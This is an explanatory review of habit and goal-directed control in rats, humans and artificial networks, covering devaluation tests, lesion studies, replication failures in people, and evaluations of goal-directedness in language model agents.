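# Habit and goal-directed control in separate brain circuits and in single trained networks

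## Two modes of control, and what it means for a network to be undivided

In the psychology of learning, goal-directed action and habit are two ways an animal can come to repeat a behavior that has earned it a reward. The usual example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for sucrose. Away from the lever, an experimenter makes the rat averse to sucrose, for instance by pairing the taste with illness, and then returns it to the lever, which no longer delivers sucrose. Some rats now press much less, and psychologists call their pressing goal-directed because it fell when sucrose became unwelcome. Other rats, typically those trained for a long time, keep pressing even though they would refuse the sucrose if it arrived, and psychologists call their pressing a habit.

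The test is run without sucrose because a rat that pressed and got sucrose could learn by tasting it that pressing had become a bad idea, and would slow down regardless of what it had learned before. With no sucrose on offer, a rat that presses less than a comparison rat that still likes sucrose must be combining its knowledge that pressing brings sucrose with its new dislike of it. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, make these the two criteria for goal-directed action: it depends on knowing what the action leads to and on wanting that outcome now. A habit is a response that a situation triggers and that the current value of its outcome does not affect. The procedure with the averse rat is called outcome devaluation. A related procedure, contingency degradation, changes the rat's knowledge of what pressing does without changing its desire for sucrose. The experimenter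 delivers the sucrose whether or not the rat presses, and a goal-directed rat presses less.

The two terms correspond to two accounts of what the rat has learned. It may have linked pressing the lever to getting sucrose, an action-outcome association. Because this association includes the sucrose, a change in the value of sucrose can change how much the rat presses. Or the rat may have linked the lever and the surrounding chamber directly to the movement, a stimulus-response association. Reward strengthened that link during training but is not part of it, so a new aversion to sucrose does not reduce the pressing. The stimulus-response account is older. Dolan and Dayan recount that its supporters in the first half of the twentieth century compared the learning animal to a telephone switchboard, while the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that a rat in a maze learns something closer to a map.

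Later anatomical work linked the two sides of this dispute to different brain circuits. The cortex sends signals into the striatum, a large structure beneath it, and the signals return to the cortex through the thalamus. Several of these corticostriatal loops run in parallel. In the usual account, set out in *Motivational control of habits*, a loop from prefrontal cortex through the dorsomedial striatum (DMS) supports goal-directed action, and a loop from sensorimotor cortex through the dorsolateral striatum (DLS) supports habit. The human counterparts of these striatal regions are roughly the caudate and the posterior putamen. The evidence comes mainly from lesion studies in rodents, and *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes the networks they reveal as "partly dissociable", so the separation is incomplete. In *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, Koszeghy and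 Passecker (2026) favor a hierarchy over two competing systems. In their scheme, the loops through the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum represent goals, strategies and actions respectively, and prefrontal cortex adjusts how the striatum engages with each option. If they are right, an ordinary lever press involves several loops at once.

A second pair of terms comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward and punishment which actions to choose. Model-free control chooses actions by stored values learned from past reward, while model-based control uses a learned model of the environment to work out the consequences of each action. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) gives the example of a student who always eats lunch at the main cafeteria and one day finds a stand there offering samples from a new café across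 campus. The samples are far better than the cafeteria's food. The next day, a model-based student uses their knowledge of the campus to walk to the café, while a model-free student returns to the cafeteria because going there has been rewarding before, especially the previous day. Model-based planning adapts quickly but needs much more computation as the number of steps grows. Looking up a stored value takes almost no computation, but the value can be out of date.

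Model-free control is not the same as habit, although many researchers treat "model-free" as the technical word for "habitual". That usage is understandable, because a stored value is a single number with no record of whether sucrose or something else produced it, so devaluing sucrose doesn't change the number until the rat presses and tastes again. But a model-free learner compares the values of its options before choosing, whereas a pure stimulus-response link contains no value at all. Collins and Cockburn report that people's goal-directed responding is associated with measures of model-based control, as expected, but that a relationship between habits and model-free control has been much harder to establish.

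### A trained network and its parts

In an artificial neural network, numbers that represent an image or a stretch of text pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the answer on. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps a very large number of times. Engineers usually freeze the weights after training, so only the activity, meaning the numbers that the units pass along, still varies from one input to the next.

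A network can therefore adapt in two ways. In-weight learning changes the weights during training. In-context learning leaves them fixed and uses information in the current input, through the network's activity. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, explain the difference with a vocabulary lesson. Each training example is a list of French words with their English translations, followed by one word from the list to translate. A network could store in its weights that *chat* means "cat", or it could learn a general strategy of finding the queried word in the list and copying the translation beside it. Both methods give the right answer throughout training, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the network has learned. The network needs the general strategy to translate *Katze* from a list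 of German words it has never seen, and the stored translation to translate *chat* when the list omits it. If the list pairs *chat* with "kitty", the network's answer shows which method prevails.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, liken in-context learning to working memory, since both hold information in ongoing activity. The ability predates its name and is not limited to today's language models. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points to a recurrent network that researchers had trained by 2001 to work out new numerical relationships from examples in its input. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, blur the boundary between activity and weights by showing that processing a query together with its context is mathematically equivalent to processing the query alone with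 slightly altered weights in part of the network. The stored weights do not change, however, so whatever the network picked up from the context is lost once the context is gone.

The distinction between in-context and in-weight learning is, by definition, different from the distinction between goal-directed action and habit. A network that answers "kitty" because the list pairs *chat* with "kitty" is sensitive to new information, but the exercise has no outcome whose value could rise or fall. A network could also slowly learn a detailed model of an environment in its weights and use it to plan, which would be model-based control that relies almost entirely on stored weights. Whether the two distinctions loosely correspond in some actual networks is an empirical question.

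Such a network is undivided in the sense that engineers usually train all of its weights together on one objective, and in the plain design every input passes through the same weights. They don't set aside one region for habits and another for planning. In contrast, the loops in a rat's brain are in place before it first encounters a lever.

Still, "undivided" describes how people build and train the network, and training can produce divisions that nobody planned. Most current language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head determines how much each item in the input affects the processing of every other item. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained very small transformers, with two layers of one head each, on a version of the vocabulary task that used images and labels. In a network that had learned the general trick, the head in the first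 layer copied information about each image to the position of its label. The head in the second layer then located the label whose copied information matched the queried image, and the network output that label. Researchers call this small circuit an induction head. Its components had separate jobs, even though it formed through ordinary training on one objective. The two researchers also compared heads across networks trained on different data and found that each head did either in-context learning or in-weight learning, never both.

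Other networks have a partition from the start. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small router selects a few of them for each piece of text, so the model uses only a subset of its parameters for each input (*MoE Lens*, 2026). Command A+, a model from the company Cohere, has 128 experts, of which eight are active at a time alongside one that is always shared. Researchers disagree about whether each expert has its own function. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as narrow specialists, some of which join fragments of words while others deal with material such as patent and legal citations. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), a pre-registered test that disabled experts in Command A+ to see what the model lost, concludes that the apparent modularity mostly disappears. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts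 Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It reports that neurons that matter for a given subject cluster in a few experts, but that the same neurons often serve several subjects, which leaves no clear borders at the level of whole experts. The dispute has little bearing on habits, because the specialities at issue are subject matters and pieces of grammar rather than modes of control.

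### Three things that "this system has habits" can mean

Someone who makes this statement about a rat, a person or a language model may be describing only a behavioural profile, a pattern of responses across tests, without claiming anything about what produces it. In the habitual profile, an action persists when its outcome loses value or no longer depends on the action. Behavioural tests are enough to establish this profile.

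The speaker may also mean that the algorithm, the procedure that leads from the situation to the action, looks up a response or a stored value and never consults a representation of the outcome. Evidence for this claim has to bear on what happens between input and output, and it can come from carefully chosen tests or from examining the system's internals.

On the most demanding reading, a separable part of the system runs the habitual procedure, and an experimenter could remove or silence that part and leave goal-directed control working. Neuroscientists make this claim about the dorsolateral striatum (DLS).

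People easily slide from one reading to the next. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* is unusually open about the first step, in which researchers observe that an animal adjusts to a change in the outcome and infer that it has an explicit representation of the outcome tied to the action. This inference can fail in both directions. Collins and Cockburn describe how a model-free learner with some working memory added can adapt to a devalued outcome much as a planner would. A planner can also look habitual if it uses the wrong model, fails to update its goal or makes a planning mistake. In *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, De Houwer (2019) adds that the experimenter may have devalued the wrong thing. Regular cinema-goers who keep eating stale popcorn may be doing so for the full experience of a night at the cinema, which stale popcorn still provides,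 rather than out of habit. A drop in responding is therefore good evidence that a goal was at work, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that none was. De Houwer advises keeping stimulus-response associations out of the definition of habit, so that they remain one possible explanation among several.

It is also unsafe to infer that two different algorithms run in two separate parts of a brain or network. Model-based and model-free control must both convert a slice of apple into a value and turn values into choices. Collins and Cockburn argue that the two may share the components that do this, and that neither corresponds to a single, separate neural mechanism. There is even less reason to assume separate parts in a trained network, because the same weights can contribute to many computations.

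AI researchers have met similar difficulties. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) borrows psychology's contrast with habitual behaviour, but much of the work on AI systems measures how closely an agent's actions match the best ones for some assumed goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through small grid mazes to a goal square. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This does not establish even the habitual profile, although it looks like a habit of collecting keys, because the researchers had not devalued anything and a model that had misjudged what the key was for would behave in the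 same way.

The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read information off a network's activity, and used them to decode a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with what they decoded. A planner would need this kind of information, so the result is relevant to which algorithm the network uses. It doesn't show whether the network has a separable part, because information that a probe can decode need not be confined to a part that could be removed.

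Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behavioural or internal measurements can make goal-directedness an objective matter. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and there is no limit to the possible goals. De Houwer's popcorn eaters present the same difficulty. It seems less damaging to devaluation tests than to goal attribution in general, because a devaluation test has to show only whether an action depends on the current value of one specified outcome, which doesn't require a complete list of what the animal wants.

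The traditional account of rats makes all three claims together: the two profiles exist, two procedures produce them, and two loops run the procedures. If a network trained as a single set of weights behaves rigidly in one situation and flexibly in another, that shows at most a difference in profile. We would still need to find out whether the network runs two procedures or one procedure that gives different results on different inputs and, if there are two, whether either can be removed without the other. A network could run two quite distinct procedures even if no lesion to its weights would remove one and leave the other intact.

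## Behavioural tests in animals and people

Psychologists identify habits from a pattern of behaviour, which they test for using outcome devaluation or, less often, contingency degradation. Both tests have several stages, and a mistake at any stage can make a goal-directed animal look habitual.

### The two tests step by step

Once a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter can make the food unwelcome in two ways. In the taste-aversion method, the rat eats some of the food and receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick and leaves it with a lasting dislike of the food. In the satiety method, the rat eats as much of the food as it wants shortly before the test. In both methods, the rat does not press the lever for food at this stage, so it cannot learn directly that pressing now brings food it doesn't want.

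A rat that has recently been sick might also press less because it feels unwell. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by giving hungry rats two foods, one earned by pressing the lever and one delivered whether or not they pressed. One group then learned to dislike the earned food, and the other learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been sick, but the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others when neither food was available.

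The experimenter also has to check that the devaluation worked, usually by offering the food and measuring how much the rat eats. Without this check, a rat that still likes the food and presses to get it could be mistaken for one acting out of habit. As another check, the experimenter can let the lever deliver food again after the main test and see whether the rat now presses more slowly. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, points out that this rewarded test can't replace the main one, because a disgusting pellet after each press would punish the pressing even if it were purely a stimulus-response habit.

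A rat that has become less hungry may not know that the food is now worth less to it. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on how much the rats pressed when no pellets were given, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

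The rat gets no food during the main test, because tasting it would teach the rat something new. Psychologists call this an extinction test, since pressing dies away in every rat once the food stops. The experimenter therefore has to compare pressing for a devalued food with pressing for a food that has kept its value, rather than with pressing during training. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, note that the difference between the two is often largest early in the test, so a researcher who averages over a long session is more likely to find no difference.

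The press rates below are invented examples for three groups of rats. Each rat takes the test twice, once after filling up on the food the lever used to deliver and once after filling up on ordinary chow. The devaluation index is (V − D) / (V + D), where V is the press rate when the food is still valued and D is the rate when it is devalued. An index of 1 means the rat pressed only when it still wanted the food, and 0 means devaluation made no difference.

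| Invented group | Presses per minute at the end of training | V | D | V − D | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | 20 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Long training | 25 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Short training, slow pressers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The slow pressers are as sensitive to the food's value as the rats in the top row, but the plain difference makes them look nearly habitual. Many studies of people use the plain difference, but Watson and colleagues recommend correcting it for the overall response rate.

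In contingency degradation, the experimenter changes what pressing achieves, which researchers describe with the quantity

ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press).

ΔP is the probability of food in a second with a press minus the probability in a second without one. If these are 0.6 and 0, ΔP is 0.6. If the experimenter then also delivers food in 60% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero and pressing no longer gains the animal anything. Food still follows presses as often as before, so a stimulus-response link would keep being strengthened, and only an animal that registers that the food comes anyway has a reason to stop. Raising the second probability to 0.9 makes ΔP −0.3, and each press then reduces the amount of food the animal gets on average. In the harshest version, an omission schedule, a press cancels or delays the reward.

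Free food can also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy eating. A 1998 experiment by Dickinson, Squire and colleagues, which Nelson describes, controlled for this by using two levers that both earned pellets. A sucrose solution also arrived at random, every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Any general distraction should have affected both levers equally. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever pressed the one that delayed the sucrose less, while rats that had earned 360 on each did not distinguish between them.

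### Training and schedules in rats

The classic evidence that long training produces habits comes from experiments that Adams published in 1982. As Nelson recounts, rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards, one for every press, and half of each group then acquired an aversion to the food. In an extinction test, where presses earned no food, averse rats trained with 100 rewards pressed significantly less than rats that still liked the food, while averse rats trained with 500 pressed about as much as the others. When the lever delivered food again, all the averse rats pressed less, so the long-trained ones had also disliked the food but had kept pressing during the extinction test.

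The rats with 500 rewards had also eaten more of the food and trained for longer, so repetition alone may not have made the habit. Adams separated these factors in follow-up experiments. In one, rats made about 500 presses for only 100 rewards. They remained sensitive to devaluation if they did this within two days, but not if they spread it over ten. In another, rats received most of their rewards free, with the levers out of reach, before making 500 presses for the rest. These rats became insensitive to devaluation, while rats that had earned just as many rewards without the free ones stayed sensitive. Exposure to the reward and the spacing of practice therefore both matter, and the number of repetitions is a poor guide to whether a rat has formed a habit.

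The rule that links presses to rewards matters at least as much. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as many. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it, so pressing faster gains little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared the two in 1983. After a first session in which every press produced a reward, their rats received 30 rewards in each of two sessions. When the food was then devalued, the ratio-trained rats pressed less for it, but the interval-trained rats did not. The researchers also adjusted the schedules of two further groups to match the other schedule type in either the chance of reward per press or the time between rewards. Neither adjustment removed the difference.

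Researchers still disagree about why actions become habits. In *Bad habits–good goals?*, Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) list a weaker link between pressing and reward, uncertainty about when the reward will be ready, and stress as possible causes. Nelson's experiments favour an explanation based on predictability, in which habits develop as the overall relation between behaviour and reward becomes familiar. Changing the schedule or the size of the reward made overtrained rats sensitive to its value again, which counts against the view that long training erases what a rat knows about outcomes.

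Other rats stay sensitive to devaluation. In experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in the 1980s, rats that learned several responses and worked for more than one food stayed goal-directed despite extended training, and in one study overtraining made them more sensitive. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats with constant access to a lever earned sucrose for every fifth press and still adjusted to devaluation after 43 sessions. Rats that worked for the same sucrose in a procedure where the lever repeatedly appeared quickly became insensitive, which suggests that a conspicuous cue promotes habits more than practice alone does.

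Insensitivity to devaluation can appear early in training as well as late. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after two days to about a month of training. The rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training but not at the beginning or the end. Overtraining can't explain the early insensitivity. A comparison of only middle and late training would have looked like a textbook case of habit formation.

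### Overtraining in people

For years, a single experiment supported the overtraining effect in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 volunteers press keys for two snacks in a brain scanner, some on one day and others on three. They then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. Afterwards, those trained on one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained on three days kept pressing for it.

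Attempts to reproduce this have mostly failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments with 304 people in total. In one, participants pressed a pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one side. Responses to the signal for that side fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the side still connected. Practising each signal 33 times rather than twice made no significant difference. Another experiment used loud noises and compared 4, 48 and 96 practice trials per signal. It found a hint of an effect (p = 0.062), but people given 96 trials were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those given 48.

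Another of the five used a slips-of-action task. People learned which key to press for each symbol to win coins, and then heard that some coins would now lose them points. The symbols then appeared for one second each, with one-second gaps between them, and participants had to respond only to those that still led to valuable coins. They did about equally well with symbols they had practised 32 times and those they had practised 160 times.

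The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, followed Tricomi's procedure closely but without a scanner. In New York, the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times during training and the one-day group 1,897 times. In Amsterdam, the figures were 11,407 and 2,105. In both cities, both groups pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, and to a similar extent. In these two experiments and the coin task, the data were about four times as probable under a model where extra training did not change people's sensitivity to value as under one where it did. This is moderate evidence for no effect, rather than only a failure to detect one. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* describes another failure to find an effect, with five times as much training but all in a single session.

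Pool and colleagues (2022) ran a version across several laboratories. Their preregistered analysis, fixed before they saw the data, also found no effect of training duration. They then sorted participants by how much they had adjusted. According to Watson and colleagues, about a third responded more for the valued snack and about two thirds responded roughly equally for both. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task produced habits so effectively that one day was enough for many people, so the extra days had no further effect. Gera and colleagues (2023) ran a replication, found a similar split and drew a similar conclusion.

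The 2025 preprint *Habits Need Time* offers a more mundane explanation, that many of the supposedly habitual people still wanted the snack. The journal version, *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), gives the full account. Participants don't have to eat the snacks they earn, so they may press because they want them for later or because they're bored. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that each added to a cash payment, then announced that one of the two would now reduce it.

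Of their 107 students, 71 fell into the sensitive cluster, and most of the remaining 36 also adjusted to some extent. The sensitive cluster included 40 of the 52 students with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one day. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one day had already produced habits in nearly everyone who would ever form them. The "insensitive" cluster also included people who had never pressed for the devalued reward. They had pressed so little in training that their scores barely changed, like the slow pressers in the invented example.

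The evidence about the earlier studies is weaker. People who still rated the devalued reward as pleasant tended to adjust their pressing less, but the correlations were only 0.32 in the new data, 0.20 in Pool's and 0.28 in Gera's. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The ratings are crude, so the true relationship may be stronger, but no one has shown that faulty devaluation explains most of the two thirds of participants who were insensitive to it. The new experiment also lacked a group that went through the satiety procedure, and telling people that gold now costs them money could encourage deliberate control. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the experiments that found an overtraining effect also used instructions.

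Contingency degradation tests haven't shown that more training makes people's behaviour more habitual. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people over three days to press keys for coins at a ΔP of 0.6, then changed it to −0.3, so that pressing made coins less likely. In the first of three preregistered experiments, each participant practised one cue for 24 two-minute blocks and another for six. The proportion of seconds with a press fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the heavily practised cue and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. A larger repeat with 147 people gave nearly the same figures. People who kept pressing tended to believe that it still produced coins, in which case they were pursuing a goal based on a mistaken belief.

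### Forcing fast responses

These findings might mean that people do not form habits in a few days of laboratory training, or that they form habits but suppress them whenever they have time to think. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested the second possibility by controlling how much time people had to prepare each response. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, participants learned which response went with each of four stimuli, either in a single session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli.

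When people had only about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, those with four days of practice gave the old response by mistake more often than those with one session. The difference disappeared when they had more time. The well-practised people then followed the new rule, so they had evidently learned it, and confusion about the instructions can't explain their errors.

Other experiments show a similar time course. Luque and colleagues trained people for three days and then devalued some of the outcomes. Participants chose correctly, but when they had to respond within half a second, switching away from the old response slowed them more after overtraining. This extra slowing disappeared when they had four seconds to respond. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, overtrained people favoured their more practised behaviour when they responded after about 0.5 to 1 second, but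 this bias was largely gone by 2.5 to 3 seconds. The bias should have lasted if long training had simply tired people or weakened their goal-directed control.

The type of response may matter as much as the deadline. Du and Haith (2025) found that choosing and preparing a movement become habitual more readily than deciding to start one. In the snack and coin experiments, people mostly had to refrain from pressing, whereas in Hardwick's they had to make a different response. That may be why the slips-of-action task showed no effect despite its time pressure.

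Hardwick's experiment changed which response was correct but not the value of the outcome. It therefore shows only that an old response can outlast a change of rule, and Luque's experiment more closely matches the definition of a habit. Neither result shows how many mechanisms are involved. Two systems working at different speeds would produce fast errors followed by slow correct answers, but so would a single system that takes half a second to apply a new rule to a familiar stimulus.

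### Inferring a habit from a missing effect

In the devaluation test, researchers call lever pressing a habit when they don't detect a drop in pressing after the food is devalued, but this result can have other explanations. Watson and colleagues suggest that the animal may be confused, may not yet have learned what the lever does, or may be trying things out because the food has stopped coming. An experiment with few rats can also easily miss a real difference. Garrett, Allan and Daw have simulated a purely model-based learner that is insensitive to devaluation.

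Weak goal-directed control is especially hard to tell from strong habit, because the test treats habit and goal-directed control as opposite ends of one scale. de Wit and colleagues discuss people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who do worse than others on these tests. Many researchers took this as a sign of excessive habits. But in one study, the patients' failures on the slips-of-action task were related to poor knowledge of which response produced which outcome, and not to how well they knew which response belonged to which stimulus. This suggests that their goal-directed control had failed, but it doesn't show whether their habits were stronger than other people's.

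Researchers who defend the dual-process account accept much of this. Watson and colleagues reply that the case never rested on behaviour alone, because damage to different parts of the striatum has opposite effects on whether rats act habitually or towards a goal. They also cite an experiment by Gremel and Costa (2013) in which the same mice made much the same lever press for the same pellets in two settings, one with a ratio schedule and one with an interval schedule. The mice were goal-directed in one setting and habitual in the other. This is better evidence than a comparison between groups, because a mouse that is generally confused or bad at learning about outcomes should do poorly in both settings. Critics also object that behaviour is rarely wholly habitual or wholly goal-directed. Watson and colleagues respond that an animal may switch rapidly between the two modes, so that a total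 over several minutes mixes habitual presses with goal-directed ones.

Some researchers test for habits more directly by checking whether a stimulus triggers a particular response rather than just making the animal more active. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press two levers, with separate signals indicating which one would produce a reward. The paper reports that their pressing was specific to the signal and insensitive to devaluation. Specificity doesn't prove that the rats ignored the outcome, but together with the devaluation result it makes confusion a much less likely explanation.

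Failures to find habits in people are usually explained by saying that training was too short or that deliberate control hid the habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* argues that laboratories cram practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar setting, while everyday habits take weeks or months to form. A diary study cited by de Wit and colleagues found an average of 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254. This may well be right, but the claim that a habit was present and suppressed could explain away almost any negative result. Forced-response experiments make that claim testable, because a suppressed habit should reappear when people have too little time to suppress it, and in several experiments it did.

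### When the tests disagree

Insensitivity to devaluation and insensitivity to contingency degradation need not go together, though psychologists often treat them as two signs of the same thing. Dolan and Dayan's two criteria are separate requirements, and each test bears mainly on one of them. A rat could know that pressing brings sucrose and stop pressing when it no longer wants sucrose, yet be slow to notice that sucrose has started to arrive without any pressing. It would look goal-directed on the devaluation test and habitual on the contingency degradation test.

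These tests sometimes give conflicting results. In the lever-insertion study, two forms of devaluation and a contingency test all indicated habits in rats that worked for sucrose solution, but the results conflicted for rats that worked for pellets. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to hippocampal structures, or to particular brain connections, made rats insensitive to contingency degradation but left them sensitive to devaluation. A researcher who used only one test would have called these rats habitual or goal-directed depending on the test.

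## Lesion and inactivation experiments in rodents

Behavioural tests often can't distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, so neuroscientists also study animals with brain damage. If the two modes depend on different circuits, destroying one should leave rats habitual in conditions where intact rats are goal-directed, and destroying the other should leave them goal-directed where intact rats are habitual. Researchers have repeatedly found both results.

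In most of the experiments, researchers first inject a small amount of toxin into the same region on both sides of an anaesthetised animal's brain. The toxin kills the neurons there but spares nerve fibres that only pass through. A control group, known as shams, has the operation without the toxin. After recovering, the animals learn to press a lever and take a devaluation test.

### Prelimbic and infralimbic cortex

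In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross published two experiments on the rat medial prefrontal cortex, which lies on the inner face of each hemisphere near the front of the brain. In the first, they damaged either the upper part, the prelimbic cortex, or the infralimbic cortex below it. They excluded five rats whose damage had spread too far or affected only one side, which left ten rats with prelimbic lesions, seven with infralimbic lesions and ten sham-operated rats.

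Each rat learned to press one lever in one chamber and another lever in a second, different-looking chamber. One lever delivered food pellets and the other delivered sucrose. By the end of training, a rat had earned about 500 rewards from one lever and 50 from the other. The researchers let it eat as much as it wanted of one food for an hour, then gave it 15 minutes with each lever. Two days later, they repeated the test with the other food.

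The sham-operated rats showed the usual effect of long training. They pressed the less practised lever less often when they had just eaten their fill of the food it had earned, but their pressing of the well-practised lever didn't depend on which food they had eaten. The rats without prelimbic cortex were insensitive to devaluation on both levers. The rats without infralimbic cortex pressed each lever less after filling up on its food, even the lever that had earned them 500 rewards.

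The groups were small, and the interaction between lesion, training and devaluation, which tests the overall pattern, only just reached significance (F(2,24) = 3.5, p < 0.05). The effect of devaluation within the infralimbic group was much clearer (p < 0.005), but that group had only seven rats.

Differences in training performance can't explain these results, because neither lesion changed how quickly the rats learned or how fast they pressed by the end of training, which was about 15 times a minute on the practised lever and 8 on the other. Rats in all three groups also visited the food tray less often after eating their fill of the food delivered there. The rats without prelimbic cortex had therefore noticed that the food was now worth less to them, but this didn't affect their lever pressing.

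Dolan and Dayan consider this a strong case that prelimbic regions are crucial for goal-directed performance and that infralimbic cortex is needed for habits to override goal-directed control. But infralimbic cortex may not be where the habit is stored. They point out that it has no known direct connection to the DLS, so it must influence that region indirectly, perhaps through the ventral striatum or the amygdala. Coutureau and Killcross suggested that infralimbic cortex suppresses goal-directed control, which lets habits stored elsewhere take over. On this view, removing infralimbic cortex leaves the habit intact but stops it from overriding goal-directed control.

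### The dorsal striatum and its dopamine supply

Evidence that the DLS is necessary for habits comes largely from Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*. They trained sham-operated rats and rats with DLS lesions to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which encourage habits, and then used lithium chloride to make some of the rats averse to sucrose. The aversion reduced sucrose drinking equally in both groups, but only the rats with DLS lesions pressed less.

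In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues added rats with DMS lesions, which kept pressing just as the shams did. This shows that not every lesion of the dorsal striatum makes rats goal-directed. But the comparison provides little evidence about what the DMS does, because the shams were already habitual, so a DMS lesion had no goal-directed control to remove.

In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, Yin, Ostlund and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for two different rewards, a procedure that tends to keep them goal-directed. Lesions of the posterior dorsomedial striatum (DMS) abolished the rats' sensitivity to both devaluation and contingency degradation. These two tests can disagree, so an effect on both is stronger evidence than an effect on one. Lesions of the anterior DMS affected neither, so these experiments identify only the posterior DMS.

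The DLS also needs dopamine to support habit formation. In *Lesion to the nigrostriatal dopamine system disrupts stimulus-response habit formation*, Faure and colleagues (2005) used a different toxin to destroy the dopamine fibres that run from the midbrain to the dorsal striatum. They gave rats extended training on two tasks, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, each with its own signal and food. In the control rats, lever pressing became insensitive to devaluation but chain pulling did not, despite equal training. In the rats without the dopamine fibres, both actions stayed sensitive.

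The control rats did not form a habit of pulling the chain, even though they had an intact DLS, an intact dopamine supply and plenty of practice. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which practice alone shifts control of an action to the habit circuit, and the type of movement evidently matters too.

A later experiment supports the role of dopamine. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, researchers used an injection to provoke inflammation in the lateral substantia nigra, the part of the midbrain that supplies the DLS with dopamine. The inflammation disrupted this supply and impaired habit learning, and a drug that protected the dopamine neurons restored it. This recovery makes it less likely that an unrelated effect of the injection caused the impairment.

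The DLS and DMS also play different roles in a task with no devaluation test. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats learned a skilled sequence of actions. Damage to the DLS and damage to the DMS had opposing effects on this learning, but lesions of prelimbic or infralimbic cortex didn't alter how the rats acquired the sequence. The two cortical regions can therefore affect the balance between habit and goal-directed control without being necessary for everything done by the striatal regions they are thought to work with.

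### What reversible silencing adds

A permanent lesion made before training is present during both training and testing. A rat without a DLS may therefore be goal-directed because it never learned a habit, or because it learned both ways of controlling the lever but cannot use the habitual one. The brain also has weeks to reorganise after the surgery, so the behaviour may partly reflect how the remaining tissue has compensated.

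Temporary silencing avoids most of these problems because the animal learns with its whole brain working, and researchers switch off a region only for the test. In *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats*, Coutureau and Killcross (2003) used a drug to silence infralimbic cortex in rats whose pressing had already become habitual. The rats became sensitive to the value of the food again.

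Since the test gave no food, the animals must have learned earlier that pressing brings food and kept that knowledge throughout overtraining, even though their behaviour gave no sign of it. Like Nelson's results with overtrained rats, this suggests that the goal-directed mode was available all along.

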